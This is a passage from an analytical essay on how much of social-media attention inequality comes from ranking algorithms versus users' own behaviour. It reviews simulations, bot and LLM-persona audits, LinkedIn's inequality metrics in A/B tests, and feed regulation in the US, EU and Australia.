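Even a perfect experiment may not yield one correct figure for the algorithm's share of inequality. Suppose researchers could observe a platform under both feeds, with users who either choose independently or imitate each other. The Gini indices in this table are invented.

| | Independent users | Imitating users |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 0.20 | 0.30 |
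| Ranked feed | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Ranking and imitation together raise the index from 0.20 to 0.60, an increase of 0.40. If we introduce ranking first, it adds 0.15 and imitation then adds 0.25. If we introduce imitation first, it adds 0.10 and ranking then adds 0.30. The algorithm's contribution is therefore 0.15 or 0.30, depending only on the order. Ranking adds more when users imitate each other because the popular posts it promotes attract imitators, whose engagement causes the algorithm to promote those posts further.

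A common solution is to average each factor's contribution across the two orders, which gives 0.225 to the algorithm and 0.175 to imitation. Economists call this average a Shapley value. The two numbers add up to the total of 0.40, but they depend on several assumptions.

The average treats both orders as equally relevant. Ranking alone adds 0.15 and imitation alone adds 0.10, and the remaining 0.15 of the total appears only when they occur together. The average assigns half of this joint effect to each, though nothing in the data supports an equal split.

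The result also depends on how we divide up the causes. Suppose we split imitation into copying likes and copying reposts, and ranking adds 0.15 when only one of them is present and 0.30 when both are. The average over all orders then gives the algorithm 0.20 instead of 0.225, although the four numbers in the table stay the same.

Finally, the average assumes that differences in the Gini index are the right quantity to divide between the algorithm and users' responses. If we compare ratios instead, ranking multiplies the index by 1.75 among independent users and by 2 among imitators, so its effect looks much more similar in the two columns.

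A practical decision should usually rest on the effect of the specific change being considered, not on the average. If users do imitate each other, switching off the ranking lowers the index from 0.60 to 0.30, and stopping the imitation while keeping the ranking lowers it from 0.60 to 0.35. These reductions of 0.30 and 0.25 add up to more than the full 0.40, but each correctly predicts the result of making that change alone. The estimate of only 0.15 for the algorithm's effect assumes independent users, which a platform is unlikely ever to have because it can't easily stop them from imitating each other.

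Researchers seldom have all four numbers. Music Lab, for example, had no group that saw songs in order of popularity without the download counts.

### Four platform designs and two orderings

An algorithm's effect can also depend on the platform's structure. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, simulated four designs with about 10,000 accounts each. The design modeled on Reddit lets users post only to groups. The one modeled on Facebook has friends, groups and pages, the one modeled on Twitter has followers, and the one modeled on TikTok lets every post reach everyone. Each feed holds ten posts, ordered either newest first or most reshared first.

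Quality in the table runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to posts that more users saw.

| Design | Posts seen by anyone, newest first | Posts seen by anyone, most reshared first | Quality, newest first | Quality, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Facebook-like | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Twitter-like | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TikTok-like | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.38 | 0.03 |

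The same change of ordering made no difference in the first design but produced a winner-take-all outcome in the last, TikTok-like one. There, about ten of some 4,500 posts got all the attention, and each typically reached around 4,600 users. The winners were among the earliest posts. Once reshared posts had filled the ten places in people's feeds, a new post with no reshares couldn't displace them. The winners' quality was a matter of luck, and their average ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 across ten runs.

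Popularity order slightly improved quality in the two middle designs. Saeed and colleagues explain that posts in these designs must spread through chains of users who reshare only what meets their standards, so the reshare count contains some information about quality.

The Reddit result is weaker than it looks. The simulated network had only 2,000 group memberships for 10,000 users, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no group. Each user was active only once on average, and a typical post that anyone saw had between one and two readers. With so little reading, the order of posts could hardly have mattered. The TikTok result applies to a popularity list that is the same for everyone, whereas TikTok predicts what each user will like.

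The simulation gives stronger evidence that an algorithm's effect depends on the platform than it does about the size of the effect on any particular platform. A ratio measured on X, where the follow graph limits part of what people see, may poorly predict what the same ranking would do on TikTok.

### Randomized feeds

Researchers have tried to separate the algorithm's effect from users' responses in three main ways. Random assignment needs the fewest assumptions, because it makes the groups similar on average in everything except the feed. But it doesn't hold users' responses constant, because people in a ranked feed see different posts, respond to them and then receive new recommendations based on those responses. In the invented two-by-two example, an experiment would compare 0.60 with 0.30, apart from any interference, because users would still imitate each other as usual.

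The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also found that switching from the chronological feed to For You increased engagement. Its roughly 5,000 participants were much too few to change X as a whole, so it measured the effect of switching one person's feed while nearly everyone else's stayed the same. Switching everyone's feed could have a different effect.

Experimenters on X also don't know exactly what they are testing, because the company controls the ranking and can change it during the study. On Bluesky, researchers can write the ranking themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment, published in *Nature* in May, that randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds its researchers had built. One imitated the engagement-based ranking of the major platforms. Diversifying people's feeds reduced their exposure to toxic content without making the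 platform less enjoyable. The researchers know which rule caused the difference, but to apply the result to other platforms they have to assume that people there would respond similarly. The participants were an unusual group, since all of them were active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans.

### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Automated accounts solve a different part of the problem, because researchers choose the rule that the accounts follow. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined such accounts with real viewing histories. Earlier studies of politics on YouTube had disagreed. Audits that blindly followed recommendations had found an ideological bias, while studies of real viewers had found no average increase in radical viewing over time. Neither kind of study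 compared a viewer with an otherwise identical viewer who behaved differently.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues took the histories of 125 American viewers, most of them heavy consumers of far-right videos. For each viewer, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the 60 videos that the real viewer had watched next. The other three followed simple rules: the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the partisanship of its channel and calculated

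preference = partisanship of the viewer's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

The estimates were positive for all three rules (0.029, 0.016 and 0.047), so viewers' own choices were more partisan than the recommendations. The standard deviation between videos on this scale is 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content a viewer had watched. When the researchers repeated the analysis with popularity, based on views, likes and comments, they found no consistent effect in either direction.

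The popularity result is the most relevant to inequality, and it doesn't support the idea that YouTube steered these viewers toward more popular videos than they would have picked themselves. But average popularity doesn't measure concentration. Recommendations could send everyone to the same few channels even if recommended videos were, on average, no more popular than the ones viewers chose.

The definition of preference is also questionable, because the real viewers' own paths already included videos that YouTube had recommended. The bots show what happens when a viewer stops choosing and only follows recommendations, but not what the viewer would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing. A viewer could watch more partisan videos than YouTube currently recommends and still be more partisan than they would have been without YouTube.

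A second experiment measured how quickly the loop responds to new behavior. Bots with a far-right history switched to watching a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. An audit whose bots watched only 20 videos after the switch would therefore have reached a different conclusion from one whose bots watched 60.

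These results apply to desktop viewing after YouTube's major changes to its recommendations in 2019. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and a real viewer's slower pace might have produced different recommendations.

### Language-model personas on X

Counterfactual bots can follow a real history or a simple rule, but they can't react to a post that the real viewer never saw. The 1,120 accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran on X could react to any post they were shown, because the language model GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, based on a fixed description of the person it was playing.

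Each of the 14 personas had 80 accounts. Within each persona, the researchers changed the age, the location or the gender suggested by the account's name for 20 accounts at a time, but gave GPT-4o the same description. The behavior behind these accounts was therefore the same, so any systematic difference between them must come from X's response to the change. On average across personas, the changes had almost no effect. Within individual personas, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, and in different directions.

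For You showed more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning content than Following, and it showed right-leaning personas less left-leaning content. But this comparison isolates the algorithm's effect less well because each account used both feeds. If an account followed an author it had found in For You, that author's posts then appeared in Following, and the account's likes in Following could influence For You. Morosini and colleagues expect this to make the feeds more similar and their estimates conservative.

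They also argue that any biases in GPT-4o cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This is convincing for the comparisons of age, location and gender, but not for the comparison of feeds, because only For You learns from engagement. If GPT-4o likes political posts more readily than a real person with that persona would, For You will show more of them, while Following will stay in chronological order.

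The accounts were also far more active than people are. Their instructions encouraged them to act on at least 20% of posts, whereas Narayanan estimates that real users on most platforms act on under 1%. X therefore had much more engagement to learn from. The accounts' behavior, though fixed, may also have depended on what other users did. GPT-4o received information about each post along with its text, and if this included the number of likes, the accounts may have consistently imitated other users.

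### A model that separates exposure from engagement

The third strategy is to write down separate equations for what people see and how they respond, fit them to data, and then change only one part. Pisani and colleagues did this in October 2026 with their model of Italian Twitter. For each user and each politician or news outlet, the model calculates

expected retweets = posts viewed × the author's share of views × probability of retweeting a viewed post

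It needs six parameters:

- The number of posts a user views is *a* times the user's retweets in the previous month, plus a constant *b*.
- An author's share of those views depends on the number of posts the author wrote, raised to the power γ, multiplied by a recommendation weight. The weight is higher if similar users retweeted the author. Two parameters, α and β, control how much similarity matters and how strongly the weight concentrates on those users' favorites.
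- The probability of a retweet is the fraction of the author's posts that the user retweeted in the previous month, raised to the power δ.

The simplest case has no recommendations based on preference. Each author's views are then proportional to the number of posts they produce, as in the earlier rule for a chronological feed, but this applies across all authors in the model instead of only those the reader follows.

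Suppose a news agency writes 400 posts in a month and a politician writes 100, and a reader views 200 of them. In the no-preference case, the agency gets 80% of the views and the politician 20%. Suppose recommendations are then added, with γ at 0.5 and a recommendation weight three times as high for the politician. Because γ is 0.5, the post counts are replaced by their square roots, 20 and 10. Multiplying these by weights of 1 and 3 gives 20 and 30, so the agency gets 40% of the views and the politician 60%. In the previous month, when both posted as often as they did this month, the reader retweeted 1% of the agency's posts and 10% of the politician's, and δ is 1.

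| | Views, no preference | Views, recommendations | Retweet probability | Retweets, no preference | Retweets, recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 160 | 80 | 1% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Politician | 40 | 120 | 10% | 4 | 12 |

The politician's share of the reader's retweets rises from 71% to 94%, even though the reader would respond to any given post the same way as before. Under the model, the whole increase in this example comes from exposure.

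Pisani and colleagues fitted the parameters separately for each of 55 months, using roughly 7,400 to 9,400 very active users and 75 to 90 authors per month. The model described users' retweets better than the assumption that everyone would repeat their behavior from the previous month, except in March 2020, when Italy's first COVID-19 lockdown began. The fitted γ was below 1 in every month, so authors who posted more got more views, but the increase was less than proportional.

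They then simulated a chronological feed, assuming that each user followed the authors they had retweeted the month before. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, though they rose in about a third of the months. Each user's retweets were spread over the equivalent of about one more author, and the audiences of different groups of authors overlapped more. Warning users about misinformation in advance reduced retweets by a similar amount but hardly changed how attention was distributed. Part of this difference is due to the choice of interventions, since the warnings affected only untrustworthy sources.

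As with the audits that counted authors in each feed, more variety for each user doesn't mean less inequality between authors. In the example, moving from recommendations to the no-preference case makes the reader's retweets more even by doubling the agency's views.

The equations also don't fully separate exposure from engagement. Twice as many views with half the probability of a retweet would produce the same number of retweets, so without data on views, the split between the two depends on the formulas. The formula for behavior divides a user's retweets of an author by all the posts that author wrote, including those the user never saw. If Twitter had shown the reader only 20 of the agency's 400 posts, the reader's four retweets would be 20% of the posts they saw. The model would still record 1% and use that figure in the simulated chronological feed, counting some of the old ranking's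 influence as the reader's behavior.

A platform could correct this with its own records of impressions, by dividing retweets by the number of posts each user actually saw. The corrected estimate would still cover only the algorithm's immediate effect, because in the model authors don't change how much they post, retweets don't spread posts to other users, and one month's simulated feed doesn't influence the next. The model leaves out the main ways a small change in ranking could grow into a large difference in attention.

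## Comparisons for product tests, audits and law

Nobody can observe how people would have behaved if a platform had never recommended anything to them, but many decisions don't require knowing that. An engineer who wants to change a ranking can test whether the new version spreads attention more evenly than the current one. Auditors and lawmakers usually need a different comparison, because they suspect the current product is unfair.

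### Inequality in LinkedIn's product tests

In an A/B test, a company gives a random group of users a new version of a product and compares them with a control group that has the current version. Most companies compare averages, but if average visits double, everyone's visits may have doubled, or some people's may have more than quadrupled while others' fell.

Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn added the Atkinson index to its tests:

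inequality impact = index in the treatment group − index in the control group

This is excess inequality with the current product as the baseline. LinkedIn calculated it for thousands of experiments. Every month, a team picked the experiments with the largest effects in either direction and discussed them with the people who had run them.

To choose ε, the index's setting for aversion to inequality, LinkedIn's researchers ask people to imagine running a company that expects a million sessions a week, 95% of them from the more active half of its users. Its engineers can reduce that half's share to 70%, but total sessions will fall. The researchers ask for the lowest total people would accept. By the formula, an answer of 900,000 implies an ε of about 0.22, and 750,000 implies about 0.5.

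Saint-Jacques and colleagues treat a rise of 0.01 in the index (A) as being as bad as losing 1% of sessions. This is accurate only when the index is close to zero, because their model values an outcome as the total multiplied by (1 − A). If A rises from 0.40 to 0.41, then 1 − A falls from 0.60 to 0.59, a loss of 1.7%.

One test examined Instant Job Notifications, which alert job seekers to a suitable opening within minutes of its posting. Engagement rose by 6.72% among poorly connected members and 2.66% among well-connected ones, and became less unequal. Applications also spread more evenly across job postings, a result closer to the question of how attention spreads across authors.

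LinkedIn multiplied the published figures by a random number to keep the real ones confidential. Such random numbers average 1 but are below 0.5 about half the time, so the real effects could easily be twice as large as the published ones. If LinkedIn used the same number for poorly connected and well-connected members, the poorly connected gained about two and a half times as much, whatever the number was.

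A test can also give the wrong answer for the whole site if it leaves some people out. Suppose eight of a site's ten members visit once a week, one visits 9 times and one visits 16 times. A test on the two most active members raises the 9 visits to 16. With ε at 0.5, the index for these two falls from 0.02 to 0, but the index for all ten rises from 0.32 to 0.36. LinkedIn therefore also estimates a site-wide effect by scaling the results up to everyone the change would target and adding the members it wouldn't target.

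Three problems remain if a platform wants to use this method for attention among authors:

- The index can improve without helping anybody. LinkedIn found that bundling notifications reduced inequality, mainly because it affected the most engaged members.
- Authors compete for places. Suppose a test boosts half of a platform's small authors, who then get 60 impressions while the other half get 40. The test shows a gain of 50%, but if the boost only moves impressions between small authors, extending it to all of them would leave each half with 50. Randomizing readers avoids this particular error.
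- The baseline moves with every launch. Twenty changes that each raise the index by 0.005 could all look harmless, yet together they would raise it by 0.1. A control group that keeps the old version for years, as Twitter's did, would reveal the drift.

### Overall inequality and gaps between groups

LinkedIn hoped the index would also reveal gaps between groups it wasn't monitoring, which would be useful because platforms often don't know their users' race or age. But an anonymous index can miss such gaps. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* gives an example with six people in two groups and a Gini index of 0.25. If two people from different groups swap their amounts, the gap between the groups' averages disappears and the index stays at 0.25. If people share only within their own group, the index can fall to 0.21 while the gap stays the same.

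The researchers used 269 million tweets posted in 2021 by about 175,000 Americans whose accounts had been linked to voter records. For each day, they calculated the Gini index and top 1% share of likes and retweets per author, and two measures of the gaps between demographic groups. The first measured the overall differences among the groups' averages, and the second compared only the lowest group with the highest.

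Days with more overall inequality tended to have larger average gaps between groups. The correlations were as high as 0.61 for single characteristics such as gender, race and age, and 0.78 for combinations of two. The correlations were weaker for the gap between the lowest and highest groups. There was no significant correlation for political views alone.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a product change that lowers the Gini index would narrow the gaps, because the study compares days and not the arms of an experiment. One enormously popular tweet could also produce the pattern, even on a platform that treats all groups alike, because it raises both that day's Gini index and the average for its author's group. A platform with demographic data for even a small sample of its authors would do better to measure the gaps directly in its A/B tests.

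### Lum and Lazovich's replacements

Auditors who suspect that the current product is unfair can't use it as their standard. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lum and Lazovich argue that the follow graph makes the chronological baseline unreliable. They suggest that auditors return to the concerns that made people ask about amplification, and they propose different measures for different concerns.

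For overtly harmful content, they would count exposure without a baseline. Auditors would still have to define harmful content and choose between impressions and reach. The platform also couldn't learn from the count what to change, since a fall in exposure after a new ranking could come from fewer people posting harmful content that month.

One option for detecting unfair allocation is to check that no component is biased against any group. Lum and Lazovich find this appealing but insufficient, because fair components can interact to produce an unfair result. For example, suppose a moderation model wrongly flags 5% of posts by established authors and 5% of posts by newcomers, and a rule then hides flagged posts from people who don't follow the author. The model's error rates are equal and the rule is the same for everyone, but established authors get 20% of their impressions from non-followers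 and newcomers get 80%. The mistakes therefore remove 1% of established authors' impressions and 4% of newcomers'.

Their other option is to measure the result directly. A platform would track an index of exposure inequality in its experiments. It would also measure reader satisfaction, to avoid making exposure more equal by showing people posts they don't enjoy.

| Version | Gini index of impressions | Satisfied readers |
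|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.90 | 62% |
| First alternative | 0.87 | 62% |
| Second alternative | 0.80 | 55% |

With these invented results, the first alternative is clearly better than the current version. Whether the second is better depends on how much satisfaction is worth giving up for a given gain in equality, which the two measures don't determine. LinkedIn's question about sessions could be adapted to ask about this trade-off, although managers would probably answer it, not readers or authors.

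The choice of satisfaction measure also affects the comparison. If the platform measures satisfaction by likes and replies, a ranking trained to predict them has an advantage. Surveys like the one by Milli and colleagues are therefore a better check on the ranking than engagement, though they cost more and cover fewer people.

This approach still compares two versions, but it doesn't require either of them to be neutral.

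### Exposure in proportion to the receptive audience

Lum and Lazovich also consider a standard under which authors' exposure can differ but should be proportional to the number of people who would want their posts. A specialist in medieval coins could fairly have fewer readers than a footballer, but it would be unfair if the platform showed the footballer's posts to most of their potential audience and the specialist's to hardly any of theirs.

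This seems to me the most plausible standard of fairness for individual authors, because it respects what readers want and still gives little-known authors a claim. But the audience is hard to measure. The usual proxy, the follow graph, leaves out everyone who would like an author but hasn't come across them yet.

In this hypothetical example, a platform has a million users, 2% of whom are interested in baking:

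| | Baker | Comedian |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive audience | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Followers | 800 | 30,000 |
| Reach | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Reach ÷ receptive audience | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Reach ÷ followers | 6.25 | 1 |

The platform seems to favor the baker by a factor of six when readers are divided by followers, but it favors the comedian by a factor of three when they are divided by the receptive audience. The receptive audience is the correct denominator, but the result can still mislead, because the baker's 5,000 readers might include 4,000 people who don't care about bread. Counting only the receptive people an author reached would be better.

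A platform could instead use its own predictions of who would like the baker's posts. But the model that makes these predictions was trained on past exposure, so it has the least data on authors whose posts it has rarely shown.

The least biased method is to show posts to random users and see who responds. If 0.8% of random users would like the loaf, as in the earlier example, a platform would need about 12,500 random impressions to get 100 likes, and the estimate would still typically be off by about 10% by chance. Doing this for 100 million authors would take 1.25 trillion impressions, most of them to people with no interest in the post. For an audit that compares groups, however, a few hundred authors from each group would probably be enough.

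The platform also can't distinguish the size of an audience from its enthusiasm with only one post. A response of 0.8% could come from 2% of users who each have a 40% chance of liking the loaf, or from 0.8% who are certain to like it. The platform would have to show the same people several of the baker's posts to find out.

Even with perfect measurement, people would still disagree about whether the standard is morally right. If readers are less receptive to an author because of the author's race or accent, the resulting smaller audience counts as fair under the standard. Lum and Lazovich note that some people see no problem with amplification that matches users' interests, while others want platforms to actively promote traditionally marginalized voices. The second group would have good reason to reject the standard.

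### Audits of language-model recommenders

Auditors of a new kind of recommender may have no past version, follow graph or audience to compare it with. Pagan and colleagues solved this by having three language models each pick ten posts out of 100, then comparing those ten with the other 90. They tried six instructions, such as finding informative or controversial posts, and five levels of information about each post and its author.

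When the models saw only the text, the share of posts written by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among rejected ones. The share written by authors aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. The share was 3.8 points higher for left-leaning authors, 2.6 points higher for right-leaning authors and 4.9 points lower for centrists.

Much of the age difference probably comes from subject matter. The models strongly favored posts about news and social issues, which made up 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over. When the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and other features of the text, the associations with demographic groups typically shrank by about a third, but most remained. Adding authors' demographics to the models' input changed little when it already included likes and follower counts.

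Comparing recommended posts with rejected ones amounts to using a baseline in which every post in the pool has an equal chance of being recommended. The differences from the full pool would be a tenth smaller, because the pool includes the ten recommended posts. This comparison is a good way to detect a model's preferences, but it doesn't show whether a language model would treat groups less equally than the system it replaced. X's engagement-based ranking or a chronological feed might have favored older authors even more, or not at all.

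The experiment also had no readers. If most people want to see news, a model that favors news is partly giving them what they want, and older authors benefit because they write more of it. This is skew under the equal-chance baseline but might not be under the receptive-audience standard. Withholding authors' ages from the model wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the model can still favor older authors by favoring news.

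### The case for governing attention

Even when measurements show how a platform distributes attention, people can disagree about whether the distribution should concern anyone besides the platform and its users. Törnberg (2026) argues in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?* that it is a matter for democratic politics.

Törnberg's argument starts from experiments during the 2020 US election that greatly changed what tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users saw but hardly moved their political attitudes. Törnberg thinks the studies were sound but missed the effects on politicians, journalists and movements, who need visibility and so adapt to whatever gets it or lose out to competitors who do. Platforms have made this competition much more intense by attaching numbers to attention and making it tradeable. If outrageous politicians are more successful, politicians don't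 need to be told to be outrageous. Törnberg concludes that an attention economy needs rules about distribution, as other economies do.

Lazar's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines communication as one party expressing something and another attending to it. On this definition, a speaker needs other people's attention as well as the freedom to post.

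*The Politics Attention Makes* (Törnberg, 2026) offers some evidence about which kinds of posts do well in the competition for attention. The study trained models to predict engagement from a post's text, after removing the part of engagement that audience size and timing could explain. On X, insults and other antagonistic posts got a disproportionate share of reposts, and posts that showed respect or nuance did worse. Neutral language tended to get more reposts on Bluesky, as did reasoning and compassion on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers.

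The text of a post predicted engagement on Mastodon too, so Törnberg concludes that centralized recommender systems can't be the only source of this pressure. Audiences and their habits also contribute, and a law that regulated only ranking wouldn't remove their influence.

The study supports the claim about incentives better than the claim about distribution. It compares engagement with what one would expect from an author's audience size, which removes most of the difference between a celebrity and an unknown author before the analysis begins. It can therefore show that antagonism brings more engagement, but not that some people have an unfair share of attention. Törnberg also says that the study doesn't establish any effect on what politicians produce.

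A more practical objection to redistributing attention is that it affects readers. A government can tax one person's income and give it to another without involving anybody else, but attention belongs to readers, and a platform can only redistribute it by changing what they see. Suppose five authors' posts appeal to 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the people who see them. If the authors get 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 impressions respectively, readers will like about 26 of the 100 posts they are shown. If each author gets 20 impressions, readers will like only 20.

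How much readers lose when attention is equalized depends on how similar their tastes are. In the example, every reader is equally likely to like a given author's posts. If each author were instead the favorite of a different fifth of the readers, showing all readers their favorite would give the authors equal shares of attention, and readers would lose nothing. The objection to equalizing attention is therefore strongest where readers have similar tastes, and weak where the platform has failed to show authors' posts to people who would like them.

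### Whether the US bill's exemptions were neutral

Lawmakers need a comparison that companies and courts can apply. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, which Congress never passed, would have removed part of the immunity that US law gives platforms for their users' posts when an algorithm had promoted them.

According to Lum and Lazovich, the bill didn't give a technical definition of amplification. The chronological and popularity orders it exempts are both easy for people to understand, but that doesn't make them neutral. A rule that always put the president's posts first would also be easy to understand.

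The two exempt orderings can't both be neutral baselines for inequality, because measuring the same feed against each can give opposite results. In the simulation by Morini and colleagues, showing everyone's posts newest first gave a Gini index of 0.32, and showing the most popular first gave 0.85. A ranked feed with an index of 0.50 would have an excess inequality of +0.18 against the first and −0.35 against the second.

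Chronological order isn't reliably more equal either. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* compared a simple timeline with a feed that ranked posts by how well they matched each reader's interests. The timeline distributed impressions more unequally on two of the four networks it simulated. On the network with the largest difference it reports, the Gini index was 0.907 for the timeline and 0.577 for the ranked feed. A law that exempted timelines would have covered only the ranked feed there, even though it was the more equal of the two.

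The exemptions may still have been reasonable for the bill's purpose, which was to reduce violence, not to spread attention more evenly. A court can easily check whether a feed is in chronological order, and users can see why a post is at the top. The popularity exemption is harder to defend even on those grounds. A platform could have escaped liability by replacing its personalized ranking with a list of the most popular posts, which would show a viral falsehood to everyone.

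### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems without relying on a list of neutral orderings. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

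Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests. A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. When TikTok introduced its non-profiled feed for European users in 2023, it said people who turned off personalization would see popular videos from their area and around the world. An auditor who used the non-profiled option as the baseline on every platform would therefore compare some rankings with a chronological feed and others with a popularity list.

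The EU's Digital Services Act defines a recommender system but not amplification. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to consider how the amplification of illegal content affects the risks they assess, but it doesn't specify what they should compare that content's reach with. Two platforms could report very different amplification just because one chose an earlier version of its ranking as the baseline and the other chose a chronological feed. A regulator could fix this by requiring all platforms to report against the same two or three named baselines, without declaring any feed neutral.

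### Australia's opt-out

Australia's government has proposed a different approach, in which platforms actively offer people a choice. It announced the proposal in September 2026 as part of a draft online safety law, and the Prime Minister's *My feed, My Way* promised Australians control over their social media algorithms.

Early reports differed on whether users would have to opt in to algorithms or opt out of them. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described an opt-in plan, with chronological feeds as the default. But *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that platforms would have to show users a pop-up that let them opt out, and that most experts would have preferred an opt-in system. *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (Scimex, 2026), a collection of expert reactions, also described an opt-out.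 *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the proposed tools were for people over 16.

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25. Users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The law also lets users sue platforms and allows fines of up to 5% of global revenue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that users will be able to start every session with posts from accounts they follow, and that the government has announced a 12-month transition.

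As of early December 2026, Australia has passed a law giving users the right to leave the ranked feed, but that feed remains the default. A feed of followed accounts isn't necessarily chronological. X, for example, began ranking its Following feed. Whether Australians get a chronological feed will depend on how the rules define the alternative.

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of people in the United States prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

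The result changes if we count impressions instead of people. Suppose the heaviest users are a fifth of the population but account for 60% of impressions. By the poll's figures, people who prefer chronological feeds would then account for about 42% of impressions and those who prefer algorithmic feeds for about 35%, so the lead shrinks from 20 points to 7. Counting impressions is more relevant for authors, because heavy users see so many more posts.

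Hutchinson reports that Meta and other platforms have repeatedly responded to such polls by saying that people claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, but that engagement always falls when they get one. Even if this is true, it may not be a good objection, since people who want to spend less time on social media could prefer a chronological feed for that reason.

The opt-out could also help researchers, but only if the law is phased in partly at random. People who choose to leave the ranked feed will differ from those who stay, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the feed's effect. Platforms could instead send the pop-up to a random half of users a few months early. Suppose it persuades an extra 15% of them to switch, and an author's impressions in that half are 3% lower than in the other half. If the pop-up has no other effect, and the two halves would otherwise have seen the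 author equally often, the switchers account for the whole difference, and their impressions of the author would have fallen by 3% ÷ 0.15, or 20%.
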